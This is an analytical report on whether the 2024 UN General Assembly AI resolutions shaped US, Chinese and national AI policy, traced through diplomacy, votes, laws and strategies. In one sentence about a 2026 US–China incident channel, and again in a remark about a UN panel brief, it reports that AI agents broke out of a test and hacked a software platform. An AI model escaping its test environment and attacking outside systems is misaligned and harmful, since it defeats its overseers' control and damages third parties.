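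The resolution is slightly more likely to have influenced foreign aid. In September 2024, while world leaders were in New York for the Assembly, the State Department announced a partnership with eight technology companies to give developing countries computing power, training and local data. The partners put its value at more than $100 million. The partnership fits paragraph 4 of the resolution, on help for developing countries, but the executive order had also told officials to work on AI for global development.

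### The reversal

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. This ended the requirement that companies report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Three days later he told officials to find and undo any actions taken under the order that hindered American leadership in AI. He did not have to do anything about resolution 78/265, because it is a recommendation and a state cannot withdraw from one.

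In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration at the Paris AI summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. One of the declaration's aims was to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", which was Washington's own slogan. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

By July 2025 the administration had also closed USAID, the agency that ran most American development aid programmes. In an AI action plan published that month, the White House complained that the UN, the G7 and the OECD had too often backed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. Two of these bodies had supplied much of the material for resolution 78/265.

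At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes. Washington still accepted some UN role. Trump told the Assembly that same week that his government would lead work on using AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could help. But the United States soon made its objection a general position. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists, among the US mission's stated positions, that no international body can impose governance regimes that constrain AI.

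The US position has changed most since 2024 on the role of the UN itself. In 2024, American diplomats led the resolution in which the Assembly says that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. In February 2026, their successors called the UN's new AI panel and dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

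In his speech to the Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports, and said the Justice Department would watch the technology. He also compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

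### What survived in Washington

Domestic policy changed less than these speeches suggest. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's memorandum with one of its own, which still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and to stop using those that fail to meet minimum standards. The safety institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept its role. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the center announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment.

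In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing. So the federal government was discouraging some of the regulation that states such as California wanted, while keeping a few safeguards of its own.

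An American official could still defend Trump's policy under the request in paragraph 3 of resolution 78/265 to develop governance frameworks, because a voluntary access scheme is one. Biden's policy also met that request, although it required companies to report their tests and Trump abolished that requirement. The request therefore can't have had much influence on which policy the United States chose.

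Trump's critics could quote the resolution, but it did not visibly make the reversal harder. No other government could retaliate, and the administration did not have to explain itself to the 122 other sponsors. A change in a country's diplomatic position would count as evidence of influence, and the United States did change its position after 2024, but it moved away from the resolution it had sponsored.

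### China's training programme

China's foreign policy followed its resolution much more closely. In early September 2024, two months after the Assembly adopted 78/311, China held a workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai for officials and experts from nearly 40 countries. On 25 September its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an action plan in New York as a way of carrying out the resolution, and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. On 5 December China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal group of states that support AI capacity-building. More than 80 countries attended its first meeting.

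These steps closely match paragraph 5 of 78/311, on training people. Their size is harder to judge because the action plan lists ten programmes but gives no budget or number of trainees. If each programme had trained two people from each of 40 countries, the total would have been 800 people. That would help ministries with no AI staff, but it is far less than the need the Assembly describes.

At the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, Song Haitao, the head of a Shanghai AI institute and a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that China was systematically building developing countries' capacity through UN platforms. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), the state news agency's report of the speech, gives no figures for people trained or money spent. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a closed discussion run by the Brookings Institution suggested China had helped more by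 releasing its AI models for free than through diplomatic commitments. If the experts are right, the larger contribution came from companies with commercial reasons to make it.

China would probably have run some training programme without the resolution, because it had already called for more help to developing countries in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and had trained foreign officials in other subjects for decades. The Group of Friends is stronger evidence that the resolution had an effect, because it is a group at the UN devoted to the subject of one UN resolution, and Beijing needed partners from poorer countries to give it any weight. But the Chinese government wrote the resolution and then the programme, probably as parts of one plan, so the resolution did not persuade it to adopt the programme.

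### A Chinese-led organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Resolution 78/311 contains no request for a new body, and the organisation is outside the UN, but Chinese officials describe its purpose in language much like the resolution's.

Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. More than 140 had co-sponsored 78/311, so at most about one in five sponsors signed. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw few high-level signatories, few from Africa and none from the West, and some called the launch more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. The organisation is only a few months old, so it is early to judge it, but the drop in numbers fits how little commitment co-sponsoring requires.

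China also tells other governments that it is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But before the Assembly's 2026 session, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and neither China nor the United States supported the call, as Roytburg (2026) writes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Each had sponsored one of the Assembly's two nonbinding AI resolutions in 2024.

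After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026). Item 6(c) of resolution 78/265 covers incident reporting, but it is about users and outsiders reporting flaws in AI systems. The channel is more like the crisis lines between the two countries' armed forces, and its timing owes more to that summer's incidents, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, than to the resolution.

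### China's rules at home

Chinese regulators did carry out one item that the Assembly encouraged, but it comes from the American text, 78/265, which China co-sponsored. Since 1 September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. This requirement is close to item 6(g) of the resolution. Chinese rules on synthetic media had already required some labels since January 2023, before the Assembly adopted 78/265.

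China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023, a year before 78/311, but has not yet produced it. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Chinese ethical norms from September 2021 already covered AI's full life cycle, so China need not have borrowed the life-cycle wording from the two resolutions, which both list life-cycle stages.

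In 2024 China's ambassador used the Assembly's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" to attack an American rule on investment. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The controls do not clearly breach the Assembly's call, and resolution 78/311 provided for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". But they do show that Beijing, like Washington, uses trade policy to set those terms.

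| Chinese step | Link to 78/311 | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai workshop and ten promised programmes, 2024–25 | Training for developing countries (paragraph 5) | Probably, in some form: China had offered such help in 2023 |
| Group of Friends with Zambia, December 2024 | Built around the resolution's subject | Less likely in this form |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–26 | Same aims, but outside the UN | Probably |
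| Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 | None; matches item 6(g) of 78/265 | Yes: an extension of earlier Chinese rules |
| Planned AI law | None | Yes: on the cabinet's plan since 2023 |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Sits badly with paragraphs 5 and 6 | Yes |

### What the Assembly built

The Assembly did more than either the United States or China to keep AI under discussion, mostly through texts that neither country had led. On 22 September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider a last-minute Russian amendment to the Pact, and then adopted the Pact and the Compact together without a vote.

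In the Compact, governments committed to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it. The two 2024 resolutions were probably not the source of these commitments. The first draft of the Compact, from 1 April 2024, already included both. That was eleven days after the Assembly adopted the American text and three months before it adopted the Chinese one. The Secretary-General's advisory group had been working on similar ideas since 2023.

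Negotiators then took almost a year to agree on how the panel and dialogue would work. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 went through at least four revisions, the last in July, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. It passed by consensus, with no country asking for a vote, although governments disagreed about much else in AI policy. The United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations, its delegate requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

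Six months later, in February 2026, the United States called for a vote on the whole list of 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed for the panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

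The panel published its first report in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 participants attended, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Although the United States called the process an overreach, it sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

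The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The priorities of China's resolution are therefore popular among member states, whether or not Beijing helped make them so. In February, China's delegate had also urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue."

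The panel's co-chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel's influence so far is on what people discuss. In September 2026 it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Secretary-General António Guterres used the panel's work to call for more oversight in his speech to the Assembly, and two days after the brief came out the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which called that meeting, had plenty of other reasons to do so. AI came up in 128 of that Assembly session's 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. AI changed so much in those years that this increase would have happened without any resolution.

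### Money and the missing report

In paragraph 15 of resolution 78/311, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties. The report was due in the session that ended in September 2026. Any influence it had drew little attention, and Tanner and colleagues don't mention such a report in their long account of that summer's AI diplomacy. A better-known 2025 UN report, on how to fund AI capacity-building, was requested in the Global Digital Compact, not in 78/311. Guterres has since called for a global fund for AI capacity-building, with a target of $3 billion.

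That fund would depend on voluntary contributions, as does the travel of delegates from poor countries to the dialogue. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly encourages states and others to offer travel support and to make their contributions public. As in both 2024 resolutions, it does not require anyone to pay.

### Votes on military AI

Both 2024 resolutions leave out military AI. The Assembly deals with that subject in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. All members can vote there before the Assembly votes on the same text in plenary.

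| Committee vote | Text | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2024 | AI in the military domain | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The Netherlands and South Korea led the 2024 text on AI in the military domain, in which the Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks governments for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The text on nuclear command was new in 2025, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records its adoption that year.

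The United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and voted against its successor in 2025, joining Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The reversal followed a change of president rather than any new argument in New York. Large majorities in favor did not hold the government to its earlier position.

These votes also qualify the consensus on civilian AI. Diplomats were already voting on military AI in 2024, but for civilian AI they had found wording that nobody cared enough to oppose.

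### A split vote in November 2026

Consensus on civilian AI ended in the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, when it approved a Russian-led draft resolution on the scientific panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release of 25 November. Russian accounts, including Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer states voted for the draft than opposed it and abstained combined.

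Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution on AI, and China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*. Much of the draft overlaps with resolution 78/311. It covers technology transfer, capacity-building, digital divides, and cultural and linguistic diversity. It also calls for stronger "digital sovereignty" and confirms the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

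The opponents gave different reasons, which EconoTimes sets out:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
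- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text did not have consensus.

The American complaint was probably about open-source AI. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, said critics had accused the draft of paying too much attention to it, quoting selectively from the Geneva summary and creating parallel negotiations. He said Russia had removed the most troublesome passages, and the remaining opposition came from states that did not want the text to mention aid to poor countries or concern about a few companies' dominance, according to RAPSI. The European objection is easier to check, because the Assembly is to review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, and may then decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. A text that assesses progress after one year gives its sponsor early influence over that review.

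Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained, saying that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. The abstention is awkward for the Chinese-led programme because Zambia co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, which voted yes, and all these texts encourage the support that Zambia said was missing.

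A recorded vote by itself means less than it did in 2024, because the committee decided twelve of its thirteen texts that way, including one on sand and dust storms that passed 179 to 3. The 57 votes against are more informative, since the texts on dust storms and on trade each received only three.

The United States had left the 2024 agreement before this vote, but the agreement does not seem to have collapsed. The EU, Canada and Australia still support the panel and the dialogue, and they objected to the draft's timing and its effect on another negotiation. They still believed in testing AI systems and helping poor countries. Russia's sponsorship of the draft, in the fifth year of its full-scale war in Ukraine, must also have lost it votes. If Zambia or Brazil had led the same text, the result would probably have been different, though the United States would have voted the same way.

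Governments seem to have agreed on less in 2024 than the lists of sponsors implied. More than 140 states co-sponsored the Chinese text, but at least 60 of them did not vote for a Russian one with much the same aims. In the Chinese text, the Assembly supports a central role for the UN only in development cooperation, whereas the Russian draft extends that role to the global discussion of AI. Governments could agree on the aims as long as they did not have to settle who would be in charge or who would pay. They were able to create a panel and a dialogue on that basis in 2025 because neither body can decide anything.

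The Assembly's plenary is due to vote on the Russian draft in December. The UN has scheduled the second dialogue for New York in May 2027, and so far the Assembly has not authorised a third.

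## National AI laws and strategies adopted after the resolutions

The 191 UN members other than the United States and China are a fairer test of whether the 2024 resolutions changed national policy. Many of them have adopted an AI law or strategy since March 2024. The documents are public, and in most cases the date when work on them began is too. The table lists eight of these laws and strategies in order of adoption, followed by a Chilean bill that was still pending in late 2025.

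| Instrument | Work began | Adopted | Names 78/265 or 78/311? | Other sources named or copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Final approval, May 2024 | Neither | EU ethics guidelines of 2019; definition matches the OECD's |
| African Union strategy | Working group requested, 2019; framework, November 2023 | July 2024 | 78/265 | UNESCO, OECD, EU AI Act |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | First bills, 2020 | December 2024 | Neither | Definition of an AI system close to the OECD's |
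| Brazil, Bill 2338 | Commission of lawyers, 2022 | By the Senate only, December 2024 | Neither | Definition close to the OECD's; risk levels like the EU's |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Ruling party's draft, February 2024 | May 2025 | Neither | Unnamed "international norms" |
| Italy, Law 132 | Cabinet bill, April 2024 | September 2025 | Neither | Takes its definitions from the EU AI Act |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | Government plan ordered, February 2024 | November 2025 | Neither | Its own definition |
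| Vietnam, AI law | 2025 | December 2025 | Neither | Definition close to the OECD's; risk levels like the EU's |
| Chile, AI bill | Earlier bill, April 2023; government bill, May 2024 | Still in Congress, December 2025 | Neither, in the government's review of global cooperation | UNESCO, OECD definition, EU AI Act, a UN white paper |

None of the statutes mentions either resolution, but legislators seldom cite nonbinding international texts in a law. South Korea's act cites no international documents, although its drafters clearly knew the OECD's work. Strategies and explanatory statements are better places to look for the resolutions' influence, because officials use them to list the documents they consulted.

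Sponsoring the American-led resolution made no visible difference either. Italy, Japan and South Korea were among the first 55 sponsors listed in the draft that the UN General Assembly circulated, while Kazakhstan and Vietnam were not. None of the five countries' laws mentions the resolution.

Vietnam's law is the only one in the table that clearly began after both resolutions, but the government had already planned AI legislation in its 2021 national strategy.

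### Older than they look

The EU's AI Act is the largest law in the table, but its text was settled too early for the Assembly to have influenced it. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on its content in December 2023. Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, eight days before the Assembly adopted 78/265, and the governments formally approved it in May without reopening the substance. It entered into force that August (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*).

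The Act is also a rival explanation for what other governments did later. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the Act was still a proposal, describes two ways EU rules can spread. Companies outside the EU may follow them voluntarily, and other governments may write similar laws. Italy's Law 132 adopts the Act's definitions. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has drafted a strategy that includes the task of aligning Ukrainian law with "the European digital space". If Ukraine later requires companies to test or label AI systems, the EU will be a more likely source than the Assembly.

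A before-and-after count would be even more likely to wrongly credit the resolutions with Kazakhstan's national AI plan for 2024 to 2029 than with the EU's Act. The government approved the plan by decree on 24 July 2024, 23 days after the Assembly adopted the Chinese-led resolution, which encourages this kind of planning. But the president had ordered the work on 7 February, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*. The government also had a draft decree in February.

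### The African Union's one sentence

The African Union, which has 55 member states, is the strongest example for those who think the resolutions change national policy. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) mentions the UN General Assembly's "first resolution on AI" and describes it as "encouraging countries to safeguard human rights and monitor AI risks".

The sentence appears in a survey of international activity that also covers UNESCO, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The drafters do not connect it to any of the strategy's fifteen action areas. They also leave out everything in the resolution about aid, infrastructure and technology for developing countries, which are the parts most useful to Africa. Their description closely resembles the opening of Reuters' report on the vote, so they may have worked from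 press coverage. The survey omits the Chinese-led resolution, which the Assembly adopted less than three weeks before AU ministers approved the strategy.

The strategy's structure is older than the resolution. AU ministers asked for a working group on AI in 2019. In November 2023 a ministerial committee approved a framework that set out the strategy's main elements, and the AU's Executive Council then told officials to write the strategy quickly. In April 2024 the AU consulted the public online about the benefits of AI, its risks, African capabilities and international cooperation. These four subjects and investment became the strategy's five focus areas.

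African governments were also more specific than the Assembly about what they lacked. The AU's strategy lists electricity and broadband, which the American-led resolution does not name, along with data centres and computing power. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called in 2021 for AI to be compatible with the African Charter, three years before the Assembly asked states to give up systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

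UNESCO contributed much more than the General Assembly to the African Union's continental AI strategy. The strategy's listed contributors include several UNESCO staff and two people from the UN's Economic Commission for Africa. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges UNESCO's "Technical and Financial support", and the final version again acknowledges its technical support. UNESCO had also surveyed the needs of 32 African countries in 2021. It therefore influenced the strategy, but it did so through staff and funding under its own mandate, which predates both resolutions.

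### Chile's borrowed list

Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill on 7 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, which Chile had sponsored from the first draft. In its explanatory statement to the *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the government calls for human oversight, transparency, protection of personal data and action against discrimination, and proposes to prohibit systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights. All of these ideas have counterparts in the resolution, but the similarity does not by itself show that the resolution influenced the bill.

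The government's own list of sources does not include the resolution. Officials credit UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, the OECD's 2023 definition and the EU's AI Act, and review the American and Chinese approaches. As an example of global cooperation, they cite a white paper that a group of UN agencies published in April 2024. The white paper is newer than the resolution, so officials could have cited the resolution too.

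The statement also contains the phrases "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" and "social and environmental well-being". Both come from the seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019, and neither is in Resolution 78/265.

One of the proposed Chilean prohibitions covers AI that assesses people's emotions in criminal law enforcement, at borders, at work and in schools, a use that particularly concerns officials. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition in the same settings, but the final Act bans it only at work and in schools. The Chilean drafters therefore probably took their list from the Parliament's version, which came nine months before the Assembly acted. A shared provision that was dropped from the final Act is much better evidence of copying than a phrase that everyone uses.

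Chile had also started before then. The OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026) describes a bill of April 2023 that sorted AI systems by risk and imposed duties on transparency and safety. Congress merged it with another bill and was still discussing them in December 2025, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a paper from Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, a Chilean university's policy centre. Nothing in this record suggests that the Assembly's resolutions changed the bill.

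### Why shared phrases prove little

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes that governments' public lists of the AI systems they use may look alike without any copying, because officials face the same administrative problems, draw on widely circulated ideas, or have only a few words for describing AI. Showing that a policy spread from one place to another requires evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of what the drafters decided.

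A phrase that appears in most national strategies is weak evidence that any one of them copied resolution 78/265. In one collection, 68 of 74 strategies (92 percent) mention ethical use of AI. If a strategy copied from the resolution were certain to mention it, and any other strategy had a 92 percent chance of doing so, finding the phrase would multiply the odds of copying by only 1/0.92, or about 1.09. The resolution's list of eleven life-cycle stages would be much stronger evidence. If half of the copied strategies and one in a hundred of the others included the list, finding it would multiply the odds by 50. None of the legal definitions that countries have adopted contains that list.

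Labelling rules are also hard to attribute to the resolutions. The EU, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam all now require some labels on AI-generated content, as the Assembly encouraged. But the European Commission had proposed labels for deepfakes in 2021, and China and the G7 had also addressed labelling before the Assembly did.

National AI policies can also influence UN resolutions. In a 2025 draft resolution on AI in Central Asia, the UN General Assembly would welcome the national strategies of Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan by name. A researcher who found the same phrases in that resolution and a Kazakh document would have to conclude that the Assembly had copied them.

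### What the studies of AI strategies measure

The most detailed comparison of national strategies is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). Of the 205 countries they checked, 95 had published a strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 were preparing one. They then read 74 national strategies, counting updated versions separately and excluding strategies that were unavailable or not in English. They recorded whether each strategy contained particular goals, approaches and principles, and totaled the results by year.

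| Element | Strategies containing it (of 74) | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 (96%) | More research funding (78/265) |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 (92%) | Ethical AI systems (both) |
| Building national capacity | 61 (82%) | Capacity-building (mainly 78/311) |
| Laws and regulation as an approach | Fewer than 30 (under 41%) | Regulatory frameworks (78/265) |
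| Human rights as a goal | 23 (31%) | Respect for human rights (both) |
| National security as a goal | 15 (20%) | Nothing: military AI is outside both |

Nearly every government had promised to support research and ethics before 2024, so the Assembly could hardly make these promises more common. Promises on human rights and regulation had plenty of room to spread, but they remain much rarer. Zambia sponsored the first drafts of both resolutions, and its 2024 strategy stresses inclusion and a fair share of the benefits, much as the Assembly does. Faveri and Bhasin found few other governments with the same emphasis.

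These totals are weak evidence against the resolutions, however, because most of the strategies came first. By the paper's yearly counts, 57 date from 2023 or earlier and only 18 from 2024 and 2025. (The counts add up to 75, one more than the sample.) A rough calculation shows how little 18 strategies can reveal. Suppose 31 percent of strategies made human rights a goal before 2024. With groups of 57 and 18, the standard error of the difference between them is

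√(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/57 + 1/18)) ≈ 0.125

The share would have to rise by about 25 percentage points, to 56 percent, for the change to be statistically significant. A rise of 10 points would be impressive for a nonbinding text, but it would probably not be statistically significant in this sample. Another flaw is that the yearly totals rise and fall with the number of strategies published. An element found in half of all strategies would be counted 9 times in 2019, when governments published 18 strategies, and 3 times in 2025, when they published 6.

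The pace of adoption shows no jump. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, an increase of 9.5 a year in the first interval and 9 a year in the second. The resolutions might still have prevented a slowdown. Counts also vary with the definition of a strategy. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, puts the total at more than 80 countries by mid-2025.

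Sources also give different dates, which matters for a test of timing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, dates Kenya's strategy to April 2024, one month after resolution 78/265. Faveri and Bhasin date it to 2025, when the government launched it. Work was probably just starting in April 2024, and a study that used that as the adoption date would find a suspiciously quick response to the resolution.

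Faveri and Bhasin also compared countries' strategies with those of their regional organisations, and found the closest match in Africa, where only two goals in national strategies were missing from the AU's. This is consistent with the Assembly influencing the AU and the AU influencing its members. But Rwanda's policy dates from April 2023, more than a year before the AU's strategy, so part of the match must come from the AU adopting goals its members already had. The link between the Assembly and the AU also rests on a single sentence.

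No published study seems to have tested whether either resolution affected national strategies, so the lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there was none. Faveri and Bhasin did not compare strategies with the UN texts. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 13 documents on AI from international bodies, published between 2018 and August 2025, to see what those bodies regard as success. The only UN document they included was the 2024 report of the Secretary-General's advisory group, and they left out both resolutions.

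### Three competing sources

Officials who wanted international guidance on AI had better-equipped places to look than the Assembly. The table compares them.

| Source | Who has accepted it | Binding? | What a government gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019, and definition, revised 2023 | 38 members and eight other countries | No | A definition ready to paste into a law |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 countries | No | A questionnaire, advisers, workshops and a published report |
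| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed by the EU and 18 countries | Yes, once in force | Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| The two Assembly resolutions, 2024 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | No | Lists of encouraged measures |

The OECD's definition has spread furthest into law. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil's Senate adopted close versions, and Chile's government openly used it as the starting point for its bill.

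Legislators needed a definition of AI that settles which products a law covers. The General Assembly's definition in resolution 78/265 describes what makes an AI system good, so a judge could not use it to decide whether a spam filter counts as AI. Sharing a definition with the EU also helps companies that sell there.

Some governments wrote their own definitions of AI. Kazakhstan's law defines it as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual work. The AU noted that no universal definition exists and wrote its own.

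According to *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a report from Cambridge's Bennett School, the OECD's principles now influence policy in more than 70 countries, well above the 46 that have signed up to them. But the OECD also keeps a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions, and a country can have an entry there even if the OECD did not influence its policy. The copied definition is stronger evidence of influence than any such count.

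On its own, UNESCO's recommendation would be as easy to ignore as the Assembly's resolutions, but UNESCO added a "readiness assessment". A government and its advisers answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes the findings with recommendations. Chile was the first country to complete one. More than 300 people took part in seven discussion groups, and the government says the results led it to begin updating its national AI policy in 2023 and showed the need for new legislation.

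This is better evidence than the AU's sentence about the Assembly, because officials describe a process and connect it to a decision, but it isn't proof. Chile already had a national policy from 2021, and a government that volunteers to go first probably wants to legislate. The research on regulatory impact analysis also found that the OECD's country reviews made no difference to adoption, though UNESCO's assessments involve the government's own officials more closely.

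In the preamble to resolution 78/265, the Assembly takes note of UNESCO's recommendation and names its readiness assessment. A country that asks UNESCO for an assessment is doing something the Assembly approves of, but the assessment existed before the Assembly voted.

The Council of Europe's convention, as a treaty, should be the strongest of the three, but it needs five ratifications to take effect. Golpayegani and colleagues report that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. By then, the OECD's nonbinding definition had already become law across the EU.

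### Influence without a citation

Supporters of soft law can reply that citations are a poor measure of a resolution's influence. A small ministry may never read a resolution, but it may well take the advice on AI strategies that General Assembly resolution 78/311 encourages UN bodies to give. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part continuously in the main international collaborations on AI. For many others, a UN office may be the most accessible source of expertise.

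Colombia shows how UN resolutions could influence national policy and how someone could check whether they did. The draft by the national planning department (DNP), *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), is dated 6 August 2024. That November, the UN Development Programme (UNDP 2024) published an assessment of AI in Colombia. The government's council for economic and social policy (CONPES) issued the final policy, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), on 14 February 2025. It contains 106 actions to carry out by 2030, at a cost of 479 billion pesos (roughly $115 million).

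A researcher could compare the August draft with the February text to see whether the changes match UNDP's recommendations. If they do, the researcher would then need to find out where UNDP got those recommendations. UNDP's digital work in Colombia followed a strategy for 2022 to 2025, so it would probably have carried out the assessment without either resolution. UNESCO's report on the country, *Colombia* (2025), came out in October, eight months after the policy, though UNESCO's advisers may have spoken to officials much earlier.

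*Uso responsable de la IA*, a guide for public bodies from Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC), lists three international references: the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's guiding principles for the international governance of AI. The list includes neither General Assembly resolution. The title of the UN reference matches the principles that the Secretary-General's advisory group published in December 2023, before either resolution.

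Four kinds of data would show whether the resolutions influenced national policy through UN advice. The most basic is dated lists of the countries that asked UN agencies for help. Suppose UNESCO started ten assessments in each half-year before March 2024. If it kept starting ten afterwards, the resolutions added nothing through this advice, but a jump to twenty would need an explanation.

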